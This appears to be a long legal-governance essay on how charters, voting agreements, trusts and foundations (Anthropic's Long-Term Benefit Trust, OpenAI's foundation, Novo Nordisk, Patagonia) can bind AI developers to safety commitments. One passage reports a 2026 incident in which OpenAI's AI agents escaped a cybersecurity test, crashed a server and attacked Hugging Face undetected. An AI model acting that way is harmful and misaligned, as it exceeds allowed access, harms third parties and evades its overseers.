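Critics object that a controlling shareholder can now take power from the board without a charter vote. A charter amendment must also be filed publicly, whereas a contract needs only the company's agreement, which a board loyal to the founder will readily give. Academics split on related questions in the Moelis appeal: Lucian Bebchuk, Frank Partnoy and twelve others defended Laster's ruling in the *Corrected Amici Curiae Brief of Fourteen Legal Academics in Support of Appellee* (2024), while Joseph Grundfest, Lawrence Hamermesh and colleagues asked the court to reverse it in the *Brief of Professors Joseph A. Grundfest, Lawrence A. Hamermesh, Jonathan R. Macey*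 (2024).

The objection that shareholders did not vote on the contract loses some force in Moelis's case. His board, like many others, could have granted the same rights through preferred stock without asking shareholders, and investors who bought at the listing knew about the contract. The objection is much stronger when a board signs such a contract years after the listing, with a founder who is about to lose the majority.

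Goosehead shows why investors worry. Its founders' approval rights last as long as they own 10% of the stock, and they have already sold enough to lose their majority. The rights originally covered the choice of senior officers, including the chief financial officer. In September 2022 the company gave that job to the founders' thirty-year-old son, and its shares fell more than 21% in a day. The founders might have got their way without the contract, but under it the board could not appoint anyone they opposed.

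An AI founder could use the same section to prevent caution. The company might promise to get the founder's consent before delaying a release by more than 30 days, increasing its spending on safety tests or replacing the chief executive. Even a board with a majority of safety directors could then be unable to stop a dangerous release. The founder could keep these rights after selling most of their stock, because the rights would not depend on a voting majority. Before signing, the foundation should ask to see the company's existing contracts with shareholders and get the company's promise not to sign a conflicting one.

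### The English rule in *Russell v. Northern Bank*

English law is stricter about what a company can promise. The leading case is *Russell v. Northern Bank Development Corporation* (1992), an appeal from Northern Ireland to the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. A brick company and its five shareholders had agreed that the company would create no new share capital unless they all consented in writing. When the board proposed to raise the company's capital from £1,000 to £4 million, Russell, one of the shareholders, sued.

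The House of Lords held that the company's own promise was unenforceable because a company cannot contract out of its statutory power to increase its capital. But the shareholders' promises to each other about how they would vote were valid, and Russell could rely on them.

The decision would probably not prevent an English developer from giving a foundation a consent right over releases, because releasing a model is an ordinary business decision, not an exercise of the statutory power to change the company's constitution. But the company could not make the promise in clause 20, because an English company cannot bind itself never to change its articles, the equivalent of a charter. The foundation would need that promise from the founder as a shareholder. In Delaware, the company itself can probably make the promise. On Laster's reading of the Moelis appeal, a charter may require a particular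 holder's approval for amendments, and section 122(18) allows the company to agree to the same restriction by contract.

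## Anthropic's trust share and founders' share

Anthropic's charter creates two special shares that carry votes but no claim on the company's money. The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and elects directors. The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company, and casts 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Together the shares stop outside investors from taking control, but do much less to hold the founders to a safety commitment. The trust can probably fill only three of the seven board seats without the founders' agreement, and the founders appear free to vote the Class F share as they like.

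### A share with votes and no money

Delaware's Supreme Court approved this kind of share in *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966). Two families, the Cohens and the Lehrmans, controlled the supermarket company Giant Food, and each elected two of its four directors. To prevent deadlocks, the shareholders amended the charter in 1949 to create a single Class AD share, whose holder could elect a fifth director. The holder would receive no dividends and, if the company closed, only the share's $10 face value.

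The share went to Joseph Danzansky, the company's lawyer, who used it to elect himself to the board. In 1964 he became Giant Food's president over the objections of Jacob Lehrman, who sued. Lehrman argued that the share was a voting trust that had lasted longer than the ten years the law then allowed, and that nobody could hold votes in a company without owning part of its value.

The court rejected both arguments. In Abercrombie, six shareholders had given agents the votes on their shares, which made the arrangement a voting trust. The Cohens and Lehrmans still voted all their own shares and had only diluted those votes by adding a new class of stock. Since a charter can set the voting powers of each class, the court also found no rule that votes must come with a right to profits.

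*Lehrman* gives Anthropic's two shares a firm legal basis. They need no end date, and their holders do not need the financial interest that an irrevocable proxy requires. But the case also shows the risk of such a share. Giant Food's owners relied on a neutral lawyer to break ties, and he ended up running the company. The board could buy back his share for $10 if four of the five directors agreed, but Lehrman's side had only two. A company that wants such a share to serve a purpose therefore has to bind whoever holds it.

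### The trust's purpose and who can enforce it

Anthropic gave the Class T share to trustees who have no financial stake in the company and must serve a written purpose. An ordinary trust needs beneficiaries, because somebody must be able to take a bad trustee to court. Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code removes that requirement for trusts with an achievable noncharitable purpose. Such a trust can hold its shares forever, and the trust document can name the people who can enforce it.

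*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement, explains that the trust's purpose matches the company's. The trustees must see that Anthropic combines profit with the responsible development of advanced AI and with the interests of the people it affects. This is much looser than a safety mandate. If the trustees kept a director who had approved the release of an untested model, they could sincerely argue that the revenue would pay for safety research and so served the purpose.

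The company can sue to enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Safety organisations and employees who notice a dangerous shortcut cannot sue unless they belong to such a group. If the trustees were too lenient, most of those who could sue would profit from the leniency.

### Trustees and directors from 2023 to the listing

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen their successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. The 2023 design has five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. A Delaware trust institution serves alongside them with narrow administrative powers, mainly to keep the trust under Delaware law.

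At first the trustees could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. By early October 2026, four of the board's seven seats belonged to the trust, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Reed Hastings of Netflix, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan held three of the trust's seats, and the fourth was vacant. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi.

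Venture investors usually buy preferred stock that comes with several board seats and a veto over major decisions. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by the end of June 2026, yet its preferred stockholders chose one director in seven. Earlier versions of the charter had required approval for certain matters from either that director or 61% of the board, but the charter no longer contained that rule by October. Anthropic's founders were also unusual in having no high-vote stock. When they began preparing such a class for the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that it would give them extra voting power for the first time.

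In the 2023 design, the charter entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major board actions. This gives them time to warn the directors, or replace some of them, before a decision takes effect. Under a separate agreement, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

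The trustees have no veto, so the trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, though Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes it as able to stop them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit adds that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves.

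The choice of trustees has also drawn criticism. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control. By October 2026 the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah chaired the trust, and its members included former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined that month (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

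The criticism matters because trustees who cannot judge a test result themselves have to rely on the company's account of it. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which should help, but the trustees still have to recognise when a review is needed.

### Who fills the seventh seat?

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and sold about 980 million Class A shares for $81.3 billion in its November listing. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

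| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

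Reports differ on how many directors the trust controls. The Reuters account in The Straits Times gives it four of the seven seats. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a later account from the news aggregator HeadTopics, says the trust elects three directors and other stockholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

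The two accounts can both be right. The prospectus cover says that the trust "generally" has authority over the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board, and "generally" allows for an exception. After reading further into the filing, thezvi described one of the Class T seats as "trickier" than the others. The best reading is that there are four Class T seats, and that the trust fills three alone but needs the founders' consent to fill the fourth.

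Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust's majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee whose consent the trust needs.

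Suppose the trustees decide that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model and that the board should replace Dario Amodei as chief executive. They can remove three Class T directors and elect three people who agree with them. Dismissing the chief executive normally takes a majority, so if all seven directors vote, the trustees' side needs a fourth vote. Stockholders led by Founder LLC elect Dario, Daniela and one other director, so the founders' side can probably also count on three votes, which would leave the decision to the seventh director.

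The founders cannot remove the trust's three directors, so they too need the seventh director's support to win a disputed vote. That director is the hardest to remove, because neither side can do it alone. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break ties. If the company has kept that rule, a vacancy in the seventh seat would give the founders the deciding vote.

### How the founders' 50.1% works

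Most founders' high-vote stock loses voting power when the founders sell shares or the company issues new ones. The Class F share does not, because the charter fixes its voting power at 50.1% of the total. If holders of Class A stock have *A* votes, Founder LLC has (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × *A*, or about 1.004*A*. If Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares, Founder LLC gains about 1.004 billion votes.

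The founders' own Class A shares add roughly six or seven percentage points to their combined total, and each founder can vote these shares separately. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, says the rules for the Class F share do not require the founders to vote their own stock the same way.

Four of the seven founders can normally direct the whole 50.1%, though some decisions need more than a majority. If the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, subject to a quorum.

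This deadlock rule could matter a great deal for safety. Suppose one founder has left and the board proposes to delete "responsible" from Anthropic's stated purpose. Three founders support the amendment and three oppose it. If every Class A share votes and 70% are in favour, Founder LLC's votes also split 70 to 30, and the amendment passes easily. If the charter had treated a deadlock as a vote against change, the three opposing founders could have blocked it. Anthropic's rule avoids paralysis, but it lets investors decide when the founders are evenly split.

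The Straits Times reported that founders can lose membership of Founder LLC if they leave, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause". A founder who votes to abandon a safety commitment can remain a member unless the definition of cause is unusually broad. The rule on sales will have little effect at first because, according to The Tech Portal, the founders agreed not to sell most of their stock for up to 365 days after the listing.

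The Class F share starts to expire when Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After a 450-day transition, the company takes the share back without paying for it. Successors can count towards the three, so the share may outlast the original group. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the share.

After that, Class A holders would elect the directors outside the trust's control. The trust would keep its Class T share, and the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. The trustees might then have more influence than ever, because no other holder would be guaranteed a majority. But thezvi expects this to happen only well after the period when Anthropic expects the most powerful AI systems to arrive.

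### Do the founders have to vote for the mission?

The available evidence suggests that Founder LLC's terms do not bind the founders to a safety mandate. Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which is a reason to give them votes but does not restrict how they use them. The published descriptions of Founder LLC cover who votes, how many votes a decision needs and what happens in a deadlock. None mentions a duty to oppose an unsafe merger or protect the public-benefit purpose, so the arrangement looks like an agreement to pool votes.

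The agreement itself would settle the question. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits Anthropic attached to the prospectus. The trust and founder agreements are Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Any safety organisation negotiating with the founders should read those two first, and should also check the stockholders' agreement in the same filing for conflicting promises.

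If the founders wanted to bind themselves, Anthropic's structure would make it unusually easy. Founder LLC and the trust each hold a share, so the two of them could sign a voting agreement under section 218(c) without giving stock to anyone else. One signature from Founder LLC would bind the 50.1% whichever founders remained, and nobody would need to collect all seven. A suitable clause might read:

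> 21. Founder LLC will vote the Class F Share against any amendment, merger or move to another state that would weaken the public-benefit purpose or the Trust's right to elect directors, unless the Trust and the Monitor agree in writing. This duty applies even if the members of Founder LLC are deadlocked. Founder LLC will not dissolve itself while this Agreement lasts.

The monitor is the independent party from clause 16, and its consent is required so that the founders and trustees can't quietly cancel the promise together. The last sentence prevents anyone from avoiding the promise by dissolving Founder LLC, which would end the Class F share and leave the votes with investors who had promised nothing.

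The founders have little outside reason to sign. Hughes gave up his votes because lenders would not finance his jets otherwise, but Anthropic completed its share sale without this promise from the founders and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30.

### How stockholders can overrule the trust

In the 2023 design, Anthropic's lawyers let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this power a failsafe against the trustees. They give no percentages, but the required supermajority grows over time because the company expected to need firmer commitments as its technology became more powerful. The trustees and stockholders can also agree on a change, and the trustees and directors could do so too until the trust could elect a majority of the board.

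The charter in force in early October 2026 had no such override. It let the Class T share become ordinary stock only if both the trust and a supermajority of several other classes consented. A LessWrong writer, loops, inferred that the power to dismantle the trust was in the trust agreement, which was still private.

The power to overrule the trust seems to have survived the listing and passed to different people. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees now hold it together. The employees' votes come from the new Class E stock, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Employees lose this stock if they go to work for a competitor, and it expires when the Class F share does.

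In 2023 the override protected investors from the trustees. If thezvi is right, the override now depends on four founders and an unknown number of employees. The employees with the most votes will be those who pledged the most, and they may well care more about the mission than the average stockholder. But they also work for the founders, and the shares they keep would lose value if the trustees held back a profitable model. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the company's staff threatened to leave unless he returned.

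How strong this protection is depends on how many Class E votes are required. A popular chief executive could probably win a bare majority, but if the charter requires 90%, a small group of worried safety researchers could save the trust. The current figures should be in the charter and the trust agreement, both of which Anthropic has filed.

A merger might offer another way around the trust. Delaware law gives a class of stock a vote on charter amendments that harm its special rights, but it does not automatically give that class a vote on a merger that harms them. The Class T share has no vote on general matters, so the founders, with the seventh director's support, could in principle approve a merger into a new company without a Class T share. A charter provision could prevent this by requiring the trust's consent, and clause 21 would require Founder LLC to vote against the merger.

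### Why Anthropic kept a way out

Anthropic's lawyers described the trust as a "modest experiment", and nobody had tested anything like it on a company of this importance. The trustees choose their own successors, so a group that became reckless or incompetent could keep the Class T share forever if there were no way to remove their control. The prospectus similarly explains that planning for the share's possible loss is meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reported that the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if the share passed to somebody who did not accept the mission.

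Those provisions are too broad to replace the trustees, because a board that wanted to release a risky model could usually describe some benefit to humanity. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only to a limited extent.

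When Bilanz called the trust opaque on October 22, outsiders still had to guess at much of the trust agreement. Anthropic filed the agreement four days later, which partly answers the complaint about secrecy but not the complaint that the trust is weak. Anthropic could have kept a remedy for bad trustees without leaving it to people inside the company. For example, the override could require an outside monitor's agreement, or take effect only six months after a public announcement.

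### Charities' votes and large investors

Two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, so he votes their shares as well as his own. The charities therefore can't vote against him, but the proxies give the votes to Amodei personally, and Rijo mentions no safety condition on them.

The proxies matter little while four founders agree, since the Class F share already carries a majority. They would matter more in a deadlock, when the Class F votes follow the Class A votes, or after the Class F share expires. The proxies might also become revocable if Amodei left Anthropic. His job as chief executive probably gives him the interest that an irrevocable proxy requires, as Herbert Haft's job did, but if he left, the charities could argue that he no longer had that interest. He could reply that he still owned about 245 million shares, but the Haft ruling left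 open whether owning stock is enough.

Anthropic has limited its largest investors more strictly. Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12%. At the offer price, Amazon and Google each held stock worth more than $100 billion, or at least 9% of the shares outstanding. thezvi reports that both receive non-voting Class N shares. The Public Benefit Fund, to which Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock, also receives Class N shares. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, who can then vote it. These sales cannot reduce the founders' 50.1%, but they can change who decides a vote when the founders are deadlocked.

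These investors can still put pressure on Anthropic through their contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so a long delay to a major model could cost Anthropic money it had planned to spend on computing. The targets are blacked out in the exhibits, so outsiders cannot tell how long Anthropic could delay a model before losing the funding.

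## Companies controlled by a foundation or trust: OpenAI, Novo Nordisk and Patagonia

Anthropic's founders hold most of the general votes and have made no known promise about how to use them. A company can avoid relying on such a promise by permanently giving the controlling votes to a foundation or trust whose managers cannot take the profits for themselves. The founder then no longer holds those votes, so nobody has to renew a voting agreement, bind later buyers of the shares or sue the founder for breaking a promise.

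In the running example, the founder would give the 60 million shares to the foundation outright, and the foundation would elect the whole board. Enforcement of the safety mandate would then depend on the people who run the foundation. They might know too little about the company's models to object to a release, or give in when staff and investors threaten to leave. OpenAI is the main test of this structure among AI developers, because a nonprofit has formally controlled its business since 2019.

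### How the OpenAI Foundation controls the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment and left the nonprofit's board in charge.

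In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Former employees, lawyers and charities objected in an open letter from the campaign Not For Private Gain (2025), and the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes. OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control. The company completed a revised restructuring on October 28, 2025.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N stock in the operating company, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The foundation also received ordinary stock amounting to 26% of the company, slightly less than the roughly 27% that The Decoder reports for Microsoft. New share issues can dilute the 26% stake, but they don't affect the foundation's right to appoint directors.

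The main terms are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025). The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval for any charter or bylaw change that harms the Class N stock in particular, including one made through a merger. Anthropic's trust may lack that last protection.

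Stockholders other than the foundation can interfere only by removing directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), this takes a two-thirds vote of stockholders, and the other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, they had 74% of the votes in October 2025, so holders of about 90% of those votes would have had to agree. They would have needed Microsoft, because the rest held only 47%. The other stockholders also couldn't have filled the empty seats, since only the foundation appoints directors.

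On safety and security questions, the charter requires the company's directors to consider only the mission and to ignore stockholders' financial interests. An ordinary PBC's directors have to balance the two. The charter's rule is stricter, but directors could still defend a risky release by arguing, as Anthropic's trustees could, that the release's revenue serves the mission.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over releases. It can order safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot join the company's board but can attend all its meetings. OpenAI also agreed to give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's safety decisions. Neither the contract nor the 2024 board document that defines the committee's authority is public, so outsiders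 cannot tell whether the company needs approval to start a training run.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general, an elected official, can go to court on the public's behalf, whereas the public could not enforce the voting agreement in the example.

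The attorneys general can act if the foundation's directors neglect the mission, for example by leaving reckless people on the company's board or by allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons. They can also enforce the conditions they negotiated, which include a public report at least once a year, regular meetings with their staff and a majority of independent directors on the company's board. They have much less power over the company's other commercial decisions, because charity law applies to the company only through the foundation.

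If the foundation's board decided, before a stock-market listing, to give up its right to appoint directors, it would have to give California at least 21 days' written notice with all the material facts. The notice period would not begin until the notice was complete. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto. To stop the change, California would have to persuade a court within three weeks that the foundation was breaching its duties. Delaware is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

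Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general agree in writing, and nobody else has to consent. A future attorney general who wanted to keep a large employer in the state could therefore release OpenAI from the conditions, though the foundation's directors would still owe their duties to the mission.

Private plaintiffs have had less success. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and a donor to it, sued in 2024 over its move towards profit and lost after a trial in May 2026. *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (Arroyo, 2026) describes him as claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its mission to the public. Donors are in a weak position in any case, because Delaware generally lets only the directors and the attorney general sue to enforce the duties of a nonprofit's board.

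On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. A state could bring claims like these against an AI developer with no foundation, so the suit is weak evidence that the foundation structure made OpenAI easier to police.

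### The same people on both boards

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card*. These directors may owe their loyalty only to the mission in one decision, but may have to weigh stockholders' returns in another that doesn't concern safety. The attorneys general responded by requiring annual training on the two sets of duties and requiring the foundation to have a second director who doesn't sit on the company's board.

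OpenAI met the second condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, to its board. He also joined the safety committee, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). On joining, Christiano wrote publicly that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

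Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. This use of the committee's powers partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But OpenAI has not explained why the committee asked for the delays or how long they lasted, so they may have been routine.

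The Hugging Face incident was a harder test. Not For Private Gain (2026) gives a timeline that draws partly on OpenAI's reports. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the AI agents crashed an internal server, and the company resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

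The power to halt a release would not have prevented this, because the company had not released the model. The committee would have had to know what was happening and stop an internal test. By September, OpenAI had still not said publicly whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

Not For Private Gain found no sign that OpenAI's foundation had staff to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". The foundation's part-time directors, like Anthropic's trustees, have to rely largely on the company's account of its own tests.

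The overlap also affects who can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Bylaws from October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to agree to his dismissal, according to an analysis by Musk's expert witness, the law professor David Schizer, in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). If the nine shared directors make up the company's whole board and Altman is the only employee among them, six of the other eight would have to vote to dismiss him.

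The foundation could instead replace the company directors who support Altman, and the new board could dismiss him. If the foundation acts by simple majority, this would take the votes of six of its eleven directors. With Kolter and Christiano in favour, only four of the shared directors would need to join them. The foundation therefore has more power over the chief executive than the bylaw suggests, if its directors are willing to remove their own colleagues.

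### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's directors tried to use their power in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board still controlled the business directly. Four of the six directors dismissed Altman on November 17, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. No investor had the votes to overrule them.

Altman returned within five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to accept. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

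Besides being loyal to Altman, the staff owned equity in the for-profit business, and many expected to sell some of it soon in a planned share sale. They could also have continued much of their work at Microsoft, because it had rights to use OpenAI's technology.

The employees' threat to move to Microsoft could persuade even a director who cared only about the mission to bring Altman back. If the board had refused, it would have kept full legal control of a company with few employees, and those who left would have built the same systems at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could stop a release. A foundation can't protect its mission through voting control if employees can take their work elsewhere.

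However, the dispute was not simply between safety and profit. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. Staff might have reacted differently if the board had published an alarming test result and delayed one model.

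Kolter's testimony fits that guess. Employees lose little from a short delay and keep their leader, but dismissing a popular chief executive threatens the value of everybody's shares. The foundation can probably win small disputes more easily than large ones, which is a problem if the most dangerous models are also the most valuable.

Since 2023, Microsoft has given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI has agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, as Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the arrival of AGI, whichever comes first. Another mass move to Microsoft would therefore be at least legally practical.

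### Does the pressure for profit always win?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats Altman's return as an example of a general tendency. It starts from the work of economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" to describe how public companies shed their social commitments.

In their model, a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to make more money by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will not settle the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Managers who fear such a bid may start polluting first to raise the share price. A foundation with the controlling votes can prevent this by refusing to sell.

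The chapter objects that AI developers have guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic took power away from shareholders, then gave employees and suppliers large stakes in future profits. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, have influence without votes because an AI developer cannot easily replace its best researchers or its source of computing power. The chapter predicts that both companies will probably drift towards maximising profit.

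OpenAI's restructuring supports part of this argument. It removed the caps on investors' profits, and the Not For Private Gain letter cited reports that investors had made their funding conditional on this change. The foundation also lost its direct management of the business and its exclusive right to govern AGI. Investors had no power to appoint directors, but they won major concessions because they could decide whether to fund the next round of computing.

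But the drift was incomplete. OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control after two attorneys general intervened, and the safety committee kept the power to halt releases, which few other companies have given to an outside body. The chapter predates both outcomes. Not all employees push for profit, and several former OpenAI staff campaigned against the restructuring. Even employees with equity may want the company to avoid a disaster, especially one that would destroy it.

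The chapter's stronger lesson is that drift can come from employees and suppliers as well as shareholders, so transferring every vote to a foundation removes only one source of pressure. The company could also reduce the pressure from employees by paying them partly in cash or with bonuses tied to safety, and it could buy computing from several suppliers. These measures have drawbacks. Changing how researchers are paid, for example, could make them harder to keep, because rivals will continue to offer them shares that might make them rich.

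The foundation also has a financial interest. Its directors cannot keep the profits, but its grants depend on the value of its stock, which Not For Private Gain put at close to $200 billion in September 2026. It also holds a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's view that a fair deal would have given the foundation more than half the company. A larger stake would have paid for more charity, but the foundation, which has to order any delay, would also have lost more money by doing so.

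### Novo Nordisk and Patagonia

Foundations have controlled companies outside AI for much longer. The largest example is Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker that sells Ozempic and Wegovy. According to the company's 2024 annual report, the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds 28.1% of the equity and 77.3% of the votes through a wholly owned subsidiary, Novo Holdings.

The foundation has a larger share of the votes than of the stock because it owns all the A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as the publicly traded B shares. For every 100 Novo Nordisk shares, the foundation owns about 24 A shares and 4 B shares, which give it about 244 of every 316 votes. The company could issue about 1.7 new B shares for every existing share before the foundation lost its majority. The foundation's statutes forbid it to sell the A shares, so a future board cannot simply accept a buyer's offer.

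The Novo Nordisk Foundation's directors mostly choose their own successors, and employees of the companies it controls elect some members. The Danish Business Authority, which supervises foundations of this kind, can remove a director who is clearly unfit and must approve changes to the foundation's statutes. OpenAI's foundation has to notify California of such changes but doesn't need the state's approval.

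Novo Nordisk's foundation showed in 2025 it was willing to use its votes. The company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and the foundation wanted to replace more of the board than the directors thought wise. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced they would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, became the company's chair the next month.

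The foundation got everything it wanted, and its aim was to make the company more competitive. This was a legitimate use of its power, because its purposes include providing a stable basis for the companies it controls as well as supporting science and humanitarian work. A foundation that controls an AI company could use its votes in the same way, to replace cautious directors with ones who want to move faster. If the founder expects the foundation's directors to put safety first, the foundation's written purpose has to do so too.

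Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, separates voting control from profits more sharply. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the company's surplus profits on the environment. According to Patagonia, the trust approves key decisions such as who sits on the board and whether the charter can change.

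The Chouinards gave up the company's value but kept much of their influence over it, because they choose and oversee the people who lead the trust. This works well while the family cares about the mission, but it offers less protection if a later generation does not.

| Company | Controller's voting power | Controller's equity | Who chooses the controllers | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
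| OpenAI | Appoints all the company's directors | 26% in October 2025 | The foundation's directors | Their fellow directors, or possibly a court in a case brought by an attorney general |
| Novo Nordisk | 77.3% of votes | 28.1% | The foundation's directors, with some members elected by employees | The Danish Business Authority, in serious cases |
| Patagonia | All votes | 2% | The Chouinard family | The Chouinard family |

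### Research on foundation-owned companies

Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange did at least as well as other companies there, measured by their accounts and stock returns. Economists once expected foundation-owned companies to perform badly, because nobody in charge of them profits personally from doing better. Most of the evidence comes from Denmark, where such companies are common.

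Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, compared foundation-owned Danish companies with those that had other kinds of owner. Foundations kept their shares for longer, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Campaigners for foundation ownership often quote the Danish finding that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

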